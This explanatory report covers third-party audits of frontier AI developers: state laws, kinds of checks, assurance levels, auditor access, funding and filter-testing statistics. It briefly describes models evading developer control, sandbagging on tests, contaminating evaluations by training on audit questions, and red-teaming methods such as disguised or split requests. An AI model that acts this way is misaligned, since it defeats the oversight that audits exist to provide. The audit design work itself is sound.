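# Third-party audits of frontier AI developers: what they would involve and why proposals postpone them

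## Frontier developers, safety frameworks and the kinds of outside check

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, an independent body checks the company's claims or practices against stated criteria and writes a conclusion. Legislators, researchers and some AI companies have proposed such audits for the developers of the most capable models, mainly because they fear catastrophic misuse or accidents. Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws aimed at these developers. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the three laws share a template, and Illinois's most notable addition is a mandatory independent audit. The audit requirement begins in 2028.

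### Who the laws cover

The state laws identify companies by computing power and revenue. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted law. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large developers.

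OpenAI and Anthropic are both above the threshold. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names them among the companies that must register with New York by 1 January 2027, when the state's law takes effect. The group is small for now, since Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number of models above 10^26 operations at a handful, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A company could not avoid the laws by moving its headquarters, because they apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use.

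Computing power is only a stand-in for danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the frontier by performance, including any system no more than a year behind the best, because capability is more directly connected to risk. But a company should be able to tell before it starts training whether a law will apply to it. California keeps the compute figure but tells its Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting no later than 2027, whether to change the definitions.

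### What counts as a catastrophe

"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning in these texts. In SB 53 it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
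- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded the final law, has the same definition almost word for word.

The legal definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that accumulates over millions of conversations, because such harm is not a single incident. Addiction to chatbots therefore does not count, although Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine it. The definition also excludes information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exception matters a good deal for weapons. A model that repeats a published textbook creates no catastrophic risk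 under the definition, so somebody has to judge whether a model is repeating published material or giving expert help.

### The documents a company writes about itself

A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. SB 53 calls it a "frontier AI framework" and requires every large developer to write one, publish it and comply with it. The developer must describe, among other things, the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, how it secures unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and how it manages models used only inside the company. Companies were publishing frameworks before any state required them to. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, counted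 twelve companies that had done so by May 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

A system card is a document a company publishes with a new model, describing the tests it ran on the model and the results. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in it. The report may be part of a system card.

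A risk report is a periodic document in which the developer assesses the risk that its models pose with their safeguards in place, and argues for a conclusion. California's law requires something partly similar. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. The public has no right to see these summaries.

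A developer might claim that its safeguards stop a model from helping to make a biological weapon. The developer itself would write the framework that sets out when such safeguards become necessary, the system card that gives the new model's test results, and the risk report that explains why the company considers the remaining danger acceptable.

### Why anyone wants outsiders

In California, a large developer breaks the law if it departs from its own framework or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about complying with it, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. But the company chooses the thresholds and runs the tests, and it may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes. It must also describe its approach to using third parties and disclose how far they took part in assessing each model, though the clause's wording apparently allows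 it to report that they took no part.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, describes an arrangement in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. It adds that California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", which suggests that the verification part is less developed than the companies' part.

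*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written for the state's governor, makes the historical argument for outside checks. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. Energy companies modelled global warming fairly accurately from the 1960s through the 1980s but told the public that the science was uncertain. On this view, disclosure rules alone leave a company free to distort what it knows, so someone independent has to check. These cases show how firms with private knowledge and a product to sell have behaved before, but they are not evidence that any AI developer has concealed a finding.

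Homewood and colleagues make a case for outside checks that does not assume bad faith by developers. The staff who carry out a safety framework know whether the company follows it, but customers and governments cannot tell, and often neither can the board or employees on other projects. Brundage and colleagues point to the ordinary pressure on safety teams to narrow a test or sign off early to meet a launch date. They also think that even honest developers have a limited ability to anticipate the risks of their own systems.

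Outside review has drawbacks too. Homewood and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information, fees, lost staff time and a false sense of security if the reviewer gets it wrong. A reviewer who needs the company's permission to come back also has a reason to be tactful. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators have told her they have to be careful for that reason.

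### Five checks that share one name

The terms for these checks are used inconsistently. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, complains that people use auditing, red-teaming, evaluation and assurance interchangeably, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) groups them all as "third-party assessment". Careful writers also define "audit" differently. Homewood and colleagues reserve it for more formal checks, typically of legal obligations, and call the voluntary kind a "review". For Brundage and colleagues, an audit includes both verifying a company's claims and judging its practices against outside standards, while in the Illinois bill it means a check of compliance. The claim about biological weapons is a convenient example for distinguishing these activities.

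**Model evaluation** tests what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might ask the model several hundred questions about growing and spreading a pathogen, first with the safeguards off and then with them on. The first run shows whether the model has a dangerous capability, and the second shows how often it refuses. Both results apply only to that version of the model, those questions and that way of asking. They don't show whether a differently worded question would get through, whether the public product has the same safeguards, or whether a thief could copy the weights and run the model without them. The Center for Democracy and Technology stresses a more basic problem, which is that it is notoriously hard to build an evaluation that measures what the assessor wants to measure. A good score on written virology questions may reveal little about how much the model could help someone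 in a laboratory.

In **red-teaming**, people try to make a model's safeguards fail, for instance by disguising a forbidden request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. One clear success refutes the developer's claim as worded, but even a hundred failures show only that these testers found no way through in the time they had. Bogen also notes that the term covers exercises with different aims. A search for unforeseen harms needs a broad mix of testers with free rein, while a test of a particular safeguard may need specialists and a fixed protocol. A company that has generalists test its biology filter for a week can truthfully say it has red-teamed the model, even though it will have learned little about the filter.

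**A compliance audit** checks whether the developer did what its own framework or the law requires. Suppose the company promised to test every model for biological-weapons knowledge before release and to hold back any model over a threshold until a filter was running. The auditor would look for test logs, dates, sign-offs and records of the filter's installation. This can uncover things that no test of the model could, such as a launch before the tests were finished. A clean result establishes that the company kept its promises, but not that the promised filter is any good. Homewood and colleagues assign that question to an "adequacy review".

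Compliance audits also depend heavily on how the company drafted its framework. A weak framework is easier to satisfy than a strict one, and a vague one gives the auditor nothing definite to check. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) cites a commitment of the form "we may also solicit external expert input", which no conduct could breach.

**An independent review of a risk report** examines whether the company's written argument supports its conclusion. A company might argue that its model could give serious help with a pathogen, but that the remaining risk is low because a filter blocks nearly all such requests and very few of the people who get past it would have the materials and skill to go further. A reviewer can question each step, asking for example whether skilled attackers tested the filter or the company only used a standard list of questions,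 and whether the claim about materials and skill rests on data or a guess. Of the five checks, this one comes closest to showing what the public wants to know, which is whether the safeguards are enough. But the reviewer may be working from material the company selected. Without a chance to rerun tests or question staff, a reviewer can find the reasoning sound and still not know whether the premises are true.

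**Government testing** mostly uses the same methods as evaluation and red-teaming, but a state body does the work. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, have both tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that they found safety problems which developers then fixed. A public body does not depend on the developer's fees, so the refusal rates and successful break-ins it reports would be more believable than the company's own. It may also be able to draw on weapons expertise that private firms lack. Its results would still have the same gaps, and a good result does not authorise a model's release unless a law provides for that. The Paypers reports that a new state-backed centre at Binghamton University in New York will have a wider role, both evaluating advanced systems and working with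 the state's oversight office to review the frameworks that companies submit.

An auditor can combine several of these checks, for example by using an evaluation as one piece of evidence in a larger inquiry. Confidence in the inquiry's conclusion should depend on the auditor's access, time and methods, which Brundage and colleagues grade in four "assurance levels".

### How texts put an audit off

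In a *fixed-date postponement*, a bill includes an audit duty but names a later year for it to take effect. For example, amendments to SB 53 in the California Assembly called for yearly audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols, starting in 2030. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained in its analysis that the audits were delayed because the young AI auditing industry needed time to grow.

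A *conditional postponement* delays the audit requirement until something else exists, such as standards, certified auditors or an agency with a budget. The trade groups that opposed the Illinois bill gave the usual reasons for one. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, they called the audit requirement premature because there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or canonical safety standards. A drafter who accepted that objection could write it into the statute as a condition. The delay might then be short or endless, depending on whether anyone has the job of meeting the condition.

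An *undated endorsement* supports audits without setting a date or a condition. For example, a company might state that independent audits should become normal practice. No one could show that the company had missed a deadline, because the statement sets none.

The fourth outcome is that the audit requirement is removed. New York's legislature passed one in its RAISE Act, but according to the NYU Stern center, it was removed during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. California's SB 53 also lost its 2030 audit date and became law without an audit requirement.

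Whether a late start for audits suggests reluctance depends partly on what happens before then. In Illinois, the duties to have a framework and to have it audited both begin in 2028, so audits start as soon as the law requires a framework. SB 53, by contrast, has been in force since January 2026, so audits starting in 2030 would have followed four years of companies reporting on themselves.

The same six questions can be put to every law, bill and company proposal:

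1. Who audits, and who chooses and pays them?
2. What do they audit: a model, the company's compliance, or the adequacy of its safeguards?
3. What access do they get to systems, records and staff?
4. Who sees the result, and in how much detail?
5. From when does the duty apply?
6. Why then?

The sixth question is what reason, if any, the drafters or the company gave. A stated reason can be checked. For example, if a duty is delayed until auditors are available, readers can find out whether anyone is training them.

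## How an audit would work, step by step

The fullest published design for an audit of a frontier developer is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues released in January 2026. They wrote that auditing as they define it did not exist yet, so the design is a proposal. Its 48 authors come from universities, think tanks and companies, and they do not all endorse every claim. Some work for organisations that test or certify products, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which would probably get more work if governments made audits compulsory. The lead author, Miles Brundage, used to run policy research at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that he launched a non-profit to promote outside audits, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the month the paper came out.

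### From scope to follow-up

An audit starts with a contract that sets out what the auditor will examine. Brundage's group wants auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended harmful behaviour, information security failures such as stolen weights, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They also want auditors to examine the whole company rather than a single model.

Accurate findings about one product can mislead people about the company. A developer might run a well-guarded public chatbot while its researchers use a less restricted model that can reach internal systems. An auditor who tested only the chatbot would miss the more dangerous model. The auditor could also be misled if the company loosened a filter after the test, or if the chatbot was secure but the servers that store its weights were not. So the auditor would look at computing hardware and management as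 well as models. Records of computing use, for example, might reveal a training run that nobody had mentioned.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own industry body, describes a smaller job for third parties. It presents their assessments as a complement to two internal stages, one assessing a model's dangerous capabilities and the other assessing the safeguards against them. Both stages concern the model and its safeguards more than how the company makes decisions.

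The contract also needs criteria. An auditor can take them from laws, industry standards or the company's own promises, but Brundage and colleagues say that no generally accepted set is detailed enough for frontier AI, so two competent auditors could disagree about the same evidence. To stop auditors from choosing a convenient test afterwards, the paper suggests writing down the questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results. It also says auditors should be free to widen the inquiry when something unexpected turns up. An auditor could do both by recording each change and the reason for it.

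The parties then agree on terms for access and confidentiality, which should cover what the auditor may see, how they may store it, who is liable for a leak and who can settle disputes quickly. At the end of 2025, developers and evaluators mostly negotiated such terms case by case and kept them secret. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association that evaluation groups formed in December 2025, has published a first common standard, AEF-1. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and rules out payment that depends on the result.

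Confidentiality has to bind the company too. If a developer keeps the auditor's test questions and trains a model on them, the model will do well on the next test without being any safer. Brundage's group wants companies to promise not to view, keep or train on the questions without the auditor's consent. Auditors can also plant distinctive text among the questions that may later show whether a model was trained on them.

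Gathering evidence is the longest stage. To find out whether the company followed its own rules for a release, the auditor would read the test logs and sign-offs, then interview the people who signed. They can explain whether they had read the results or only heard that everything was fine. The auditor can then repeat a sample of the tests to see whether the company reported them correctly. The auditor would check these sources against each other, because a checklist can be complete even if everyone treated it as a formality. If the company withholds evidence without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it, as financial auditing standards already allow.

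This work can go badly for mundane reasons. Evaluators have run into strict limits on how many questions they may send, software faults that appeared only after hours of testing, and developers who changed the model halfway through. They have rarely had more than a few weeks for testing, and often only days. For such cases, France's AI evaluation institute advises evaluators to first work out what matters to the decision at hand, according to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute.

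The auditor next writes draft findings and shows them to the company. The company can correct factual errors and supply missing evidence, and the auditor should record any objections and its response to them. Remaining disputes would go to arbitration. The company may also repair faults before publication, which is good for users, but the final report could then give too favourable a view of the company unless the auditor describes the original fault as well as the repair.

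The report would have at least two versions. The board, senior executives and sometimes a regulator would get the full text. The public would get a summary of the scope, the conclusions and how much confidence the conclusions deserve, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. Some legislators have wanted more public disclosure. *AI Audits*, a memo that compares state proposals, describes a 2025 Michigan bill that would require developers to publish the audit report within 90 days and justify any redactions, and would let the state's attorney general inspect the unredacted copy.

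Some secrecy protects the public as well as the company. Canada's AI safety institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods, but should withhold working techniques for defeating safeguards and test material about weapons.

The findings begin to go out of date after publication. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors return once or twice a year to examine slow-moving matters such as management and safety culture. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor daily changes, such as a new filter setting. A certificate would lapse automatically when the facts behind it changed. Nobody has agreed on how large a change should cancel a certificate, and if every small update did, no company would hold one for long.

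### Four levels of confidence

The paper calls its four grades of confidence AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs in this table are rough estimates from the paper, which describes them as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Evidence and access | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on and off; some internal documents and interviews | Three weeks of testing found no reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack | Concealment, undisclosed models, abilities that take skill to draw out |
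| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; $1 million or more | A partial view of the model's internal workings; samples of logs and training data; safety documents; interviews across departments | The company's test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release rule for this model | Problems outside the samples, sustained deception |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Weights, training data, and any system, record or relevant employee; automated monitoring | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size took place | Tampering with the monitoring tools, collusion between several parties |
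| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The levels differ mainly in how much auditors take on trust. At AAL-1, they accept most of the company's statements, and by the paper's own account, some other professions would not call this an audit. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They also check that the model they are testing is the one the public uses, by comparing statistical patterns in the answers. But they still assume the company is not actively deceiving them.

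AAL-3 is meant to catch most deception, but according to the paper, a very suspicious outsider would not rely on it when the stakes were extreme. The idea for AAL-4 comes from arms control, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can. AAL-4 could be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. As an illustration, they suggest counting a company as leading if it has produced a system in the past year that was within three months of the best at the time. Their reasons are mostly practical. AAL-1 was about the highest level anyone had achieved by the end of 2025, and they count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples. Higher levels cost more, so the extra confidence has to be worth the money.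 In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They gave early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, but only if large investments began soon.

Audits at the level recommended for immediate use cannot detect intentional concealment, and auditors could not test for it with much confidence before AAL-3. This limit is acceptable if the main worry is honest error or carelessness, but it is much less reassuring to someone who fears that AI companies will be as deceptive as tobacco companies were.

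AAL-3 is so hard because it requires proving that nothing is missing. An auditor can check every document the company provides and still not know about one it withheld. Important actions may also leave little trace. An employee could switch off a safety feature in a moment, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. The paper's simpler remedies are to reward whistleblowers and to place auditors inside the company with an ordinary employee's access. A more technical one is to account for all of the company's computing power, so that a large secret training run would show up as a gap in the records. Some of the mathematical tools for this are still too slow to use at scale.

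### What auditors could see

The least intrusive option is for the auditor to question the model through the public interface, like any other user. This can reveal dangerous answers and weak filters in the product as sold. It creates almost no security risk for the developer, since anyone can already do it. But a refusal is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the information needed to make a pathogen, or it may have been trained to withhold it.

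To find out which, an auditor needs a version of the model without its safeguards. Developers call one kind a "helpful-only" model because it tries to help with almost any request. Testing this version gives a better idea of what could happen if the safeguards failed. But anyone who stole the auditor's password would get the same unrestricted help. A developer can reduce this risk by letting the auditor use the model only on a monitored company laptop or in a controlled room.

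Internal documents such as incident reports, meeting notes and unredacted risk assessments may show things that talking to a model can't, for example that managers overruled a concern raised by staff, or that the company published its best result and left out three worse ones. These documents also contain trade secrets and sometimes describe weaknesses in the company's defences. Companies considering a merger handle a similar problem with "clean teams", whose members may read a rival's confidential papers but take no part in decisions where the knowledge would be an advantage. An auditor of an AI company could use a similar arrangement, or split the documents among several people so that nobody sees them all.

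Training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training, let an auditor trace when a dangerous ability appeared. The training data may show whether the model had already seen the questions in a safety test, which would make its score meaningless. However, the data may include personal information that privacy law protects, and export controls may prevent foreign auditors from seeing some technical material. A competitor could also learn a good deal about how the company builds its models. Running searches on the company's own machines and taking away only the results would avoid most of these problems.

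The weights are the most sensitive item. With them, an auditor can study the model's internal calculations for signs of "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test) and train the model a little further to see whether it has hidden abilities. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's filters, so an auditor should not take them off the premises. Instead, the auditor can send instructions to a secured machine and get back only the measurements.

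Staff interviews do not fit neatly on this scale, because they need no access to the model and an auditor can hold them at any assurance level. They may be the quickest way to learn that a written rule is not followed in practice. Their main security risk is that someone reveals sensitive information, which confidentiality agreements can limit. Employees also take a risk by speaking and may fear for their jobs. Protected whistleblower channels help, as does interviewing enough people that managers cannot easily guess who said what.

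Brundage's group found that, by the end of 2025, outside evaluators had rarely if ever received training data or a model's internals, though a few had received deeper access than the public has. Even in a secure room, the company may be able to watch the auditor's tests if it owns the room and the computers.

A trial in August 2026 addressed that problem. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial Google model, inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even its operator should not be able to read. After both sides approved the code, the encrypted test questions and the model's weights entered the enclave, and AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers. This kept the weights from AVERI and the questions from Google. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own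 private questions. The trial was progress, because earlier ones had used only small models that were not in commercial service. But the method only keeps questions and weights secret while a model's behaviour is tested, so it would not help an auditor who needs to know whether a manager ignored a warning.

### Who would do the work

Accounting firms have large staffs, rules on independence and long experience with confidential records. With little new training, they could check whether a company followed its release procedure, but most would need outside help to judge whether a biology test was any good. Financial auditing has also suffered from box-ticking, in which auditors complete every step but miss the larger problem.

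Specialist companies and non-profits such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which studies deception by models, know how to test a frontier model, but they are small. Brundage and colleagues put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at 15 to 20, and they think specialised organisations, including government institutes, employ only a few hundred people full time on such work. Even the non-profits depend on developers for access, although donations can reduce their need for fees. A small organisation may also decline to audit the most dangerous systems because it could not survive a lawsuit over its findings. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice.

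Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that AVERI is not trying to be the auditor, apart from some pilot projects. The Decoder reports that AVERI has raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. If it ever audited those companies, it would need to explain how it keeps these donors from influencing the audits.

Governments could also license private bodies to do the audits, as several American bills propose. A licence gives the public some assurance that the auditor is competent, and the threat of losing it gives the auditor a reason to be careful. But a licence alone does not make the auditor independent of the company paying for the audit.

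Government institutes don't depend on developers' fees, and they can operate at a larger scale. The UK AI Security Institute is much larger than the private groups, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. But governments struggle to match the industry's salaries and keep up with its pace. Brundage's group also worries about making one institution responsible for both regulating companies and inspecting them. Governments themselves see a need for evaluators outside government. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which brings together ten government members, calls third-party evaluators "crucial" to the trusted adoption of advanced AI.

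No single candidate has all the necessary skills, so the auditor should probably be a mixed team. *AI Audits* recommends one, and the Michigan bill would require auditors to have experts in both corporate compliance and the safety of AI models. In the design by Brundage and colleagues, a lead auditor would hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole report. A public body would write or approve the standards, inspect the auditors' work and remove bad auditors. The American model for this is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

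### Who would pay

The simplest arrangement is for the company to choose and pay its auditor. This needs no new institution, and the business that creates the risk bears the cost. But an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee does not depend on the result. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting for it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client.

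A common safeguard limits how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, with 10% or 15% as typical warning levels. This would be hard to apply to frontier AI, because a firm needs at least seven clients to keep each one at or below 15%, and there are not many frontier developers. A large accounting firm could meet the limit easily because it has thousands of other clients, but a specialist group might find it impossible.

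To break this link, Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund. Companies would contribute about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and an independent non-profit would choose the assessors and pay them from the fund. They calculated that each leading company would pay between $10 million and $50 million. By the estimates of Brundage and colleagues, even the lower figure would cover a year of auditing at the highest levels. The formula might need adjusting, though, because a company that rents its computers may have much less capital spending than one that builds data centres, even if their models are equally dangerous.

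The larger weakness of a voluntary fund is that a company can leave it after a bad report. A compulsory levy on the industry would prevent that, and an independent body could still choose the auditors. The levy would need a law, and the companies would argue over how to divide the bill. The state could also fund audits from general taxation. Auditors would then have no financial tie to developers, but taxpayers would pay to check very rich companies, and a government that disliked the audits could cut the budget.

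Insurers could also pay for audits, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk. However, some have begun to exclude AI from their policies, and an insurer that does not cover a catastrophe has little reason to pay for an audit of that risk. Brundage and colleagues do not choose among these funding models, and they say there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, apart from a few studies such as an experiment with pollution auditors in India. But they say that at the highest levels of scrutiny, AAL-3 and above, the money would have to come from someone other than the company under audit.

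### One claim at two levels

Suppose a developer says its filter blocks 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. At AAL-1, the auditor might have three weeks and an interface that lets them switch the filter on and off. They would first write questions the developer has never seen and ask the model those questions with the filter off. They would drop any question the model cannot or will not answer, since it would show little about the filter. They would then ask the rest with the filter on and have experts grade any answers that get through.

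The number of questions affects how precisely the audit can measure the filter's block rate. If the filter blocked 99 out of 100, the measured rate would be 99%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 94.6% to 99.97%. The company's claim could be right, or the filter could be letting through five times as many requests as the company says.

To support the claim properly, the auditor needs a sample so large that a worse filter would be unlikely to pass. If a filter blocks 99% of requests, the chance that it stops all of *n* independent ones is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, or 0.99^*n*. The auditor wants this chance to be no more than 5%:

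0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The auditor needs to test 299 requests without a failure to say, with 95% confidence, that the filter blocks at least 99% of such requests. Allowing one failure raises the number to 473, and allowing two raises it to 628. The auditor has to choose the number in advance, because adding requests until the result looks good can make a poor filter pass.

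A small sample can also be unfair to the company. A filter that blocks 99.5% of requests is better than advertised, but it would let through at least one of 299 about 78% of the time and so fail the strict version of the test. If the experts grading the answers miss one harmful answer in five, the auditor needs 373 clean results instead of 299.

The calculation assumes that the requests are independent, and an auditor can easily violate that assumption. An auditor might write 30 questions and reword each one ten times to reach 300. If the filter catches one wording, it will probably catch the others too. With a correlation of 0.5 between wordings of the same question, those 300 requests carry about as much information as 55 independent ones, and a perfect score would support a block rate of only about 95%.

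With a good sample, the auditor could report at AAL-1 that this version of the filter very probably blocks at least 99% of requests like those in the test. The auditor would be relying on the company's word that customers get the same filter, and would know little about how well it works against people who use cleverer methods than the testers did.

An audit at AAL-3 would examine both problems. The auditor would divide attacks into types, such as plain questions, disguised questions, questions in rare languages, tasks split into small steps, and automated attacks. A good average could hide a complete failure against one type, so each type needs its own 299 requests, or 1,495 in all. By a cautious calculation, 95% confidence in all five results at once would require 2,295 requests. Specialists would also study how the filter works and design new attacks against it. Because they would choose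 the requests most likely to succeed, their results would show how the filter can fail but would not give a representative average.

The auditor would then examine the filter in daily use. From company records, the auditor could learn when the filter was off, which customers had an exemption and which employees could use an unfiltered model. Counting the harmful requests that slip through is harder, because the filter does not flag its own misses. If one request in 10,000 were harmful and the filter missed 1% of those, about one request in a million would be a miss, and the auditor would have to read about three million at random for a 95% chance of finding one. A better method is to send test requests from ordinary-looking accounts every month and check whether the filter catches them.

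Even if the safeguard does block 99% of attempts, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. To judge whether the safeguard is adequate, an auditor would also need to find out how many attempts the company allows before it closes an account, and how easily the same person can open another.

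## Audit clauses in the California and New York bills, 2024 to 2025

In 2024 and 2025, three state bills on frontier AI contained an audit requirement at some stage, but none became law with it. California's SB 1047 still had the requirement when the governor vetoed the bill. New York legislators cut it from the RAISE Act before passing the act. A committee added an audit requirement to California's SB 53 in July 2025, with a start date of 2030, but it had been removed by early September.

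### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took at least 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. From 1 January 2026, their developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance with the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July, summarises SB 1047's requirements. Before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down completely and reasonable measures against critical harm. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable such harm, and make reasonable efforts to put safeguards in place. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

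This was formally a compliance audit, but the word "reasonable" would have made it more demanding than most. An auditor cannot confirm that safeguards are reasonable just by checking that a company followed its own plan. If a filter blocked 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, for instance, the auditor would have had to consider whether 99% was good enough. That is close to what Homewood and colleagues call an adequacy review.

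The bill would also have created a new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, to set auditing standards. Developers would have had to make redacted copies of the required records available to the public and the attorney general, who could have requested the full copies.

The start date left about fifteen months after the governor's decision for the state to set up the board, write the standards and find auditors. That was tight but perhaps possible, at least for audits at the lowest assurance level, AAL-1.

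Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost, even though smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought it imposed strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large system, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

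Newsom does not object to audits in the passages of his veto message that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face enforceable consequences. These passages give little reason to think the audit clause caused the veto, but they don't show that he would have signed a narrower bill that included audits.

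### The RAISE Act lost its audit before it passed

Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act in New York on 5 March 2025. The original text, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), allowed almost no delay. Large developers would have had to hire an auditor each year, starting when the act took effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. A company that became a large developer later would have had ninety days from the date it qualified. According to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, the act became law on 19 December 2025, so under the original wording the audit duty would have started on 19 March 2026.

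The bill would have required the auditor's report to assess in detail the steps the developer had taken to comply, list any breaches and recommend improvements. The report would also have examined the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had enough power to do the job. The lead auditor would have had to sign the report, and the developer would then have had to publish it with redactions, send that version to the attorney general and hand over the full text on request.

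Like SB 1047, the New York bill prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The auditor would also have checked compliance with that prohibition, so the report would have had to cover more than paperwork.

The clause had weaknesses. The developer would have chosen and paid the auditor, and the bill did not define "independent". It would not have prevented an accounting firm from auditing a developer while selling it consulting services, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron. The auditor would have had to follow "best practices", but the bill did not assign anyone to write them down.

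New York's legislature passed a later version, print B. *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025) announced the Senate vote on 12 June, and a law firm's summary, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (Hunton, 2025), confirms that print B was the version that passed. The New York State Assembly's text of print B contains no audit requirement.

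This contradicts the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which says the legislature passed an audit requirement and later negotiations removed it. The act did change later, but the audit requirement had already been removed.

Print B also removed a requirement that would have helped an auditor, which was that a developer write its safety protocol in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it. The replacement was much vaguer, requiring only that the protocol enable the developer or a third party to comply with the act. Print B also removed the section protecting employees who report dangers. Developers still had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat their safety tests, but they no longer had to bring in an outsider to check their compliance.

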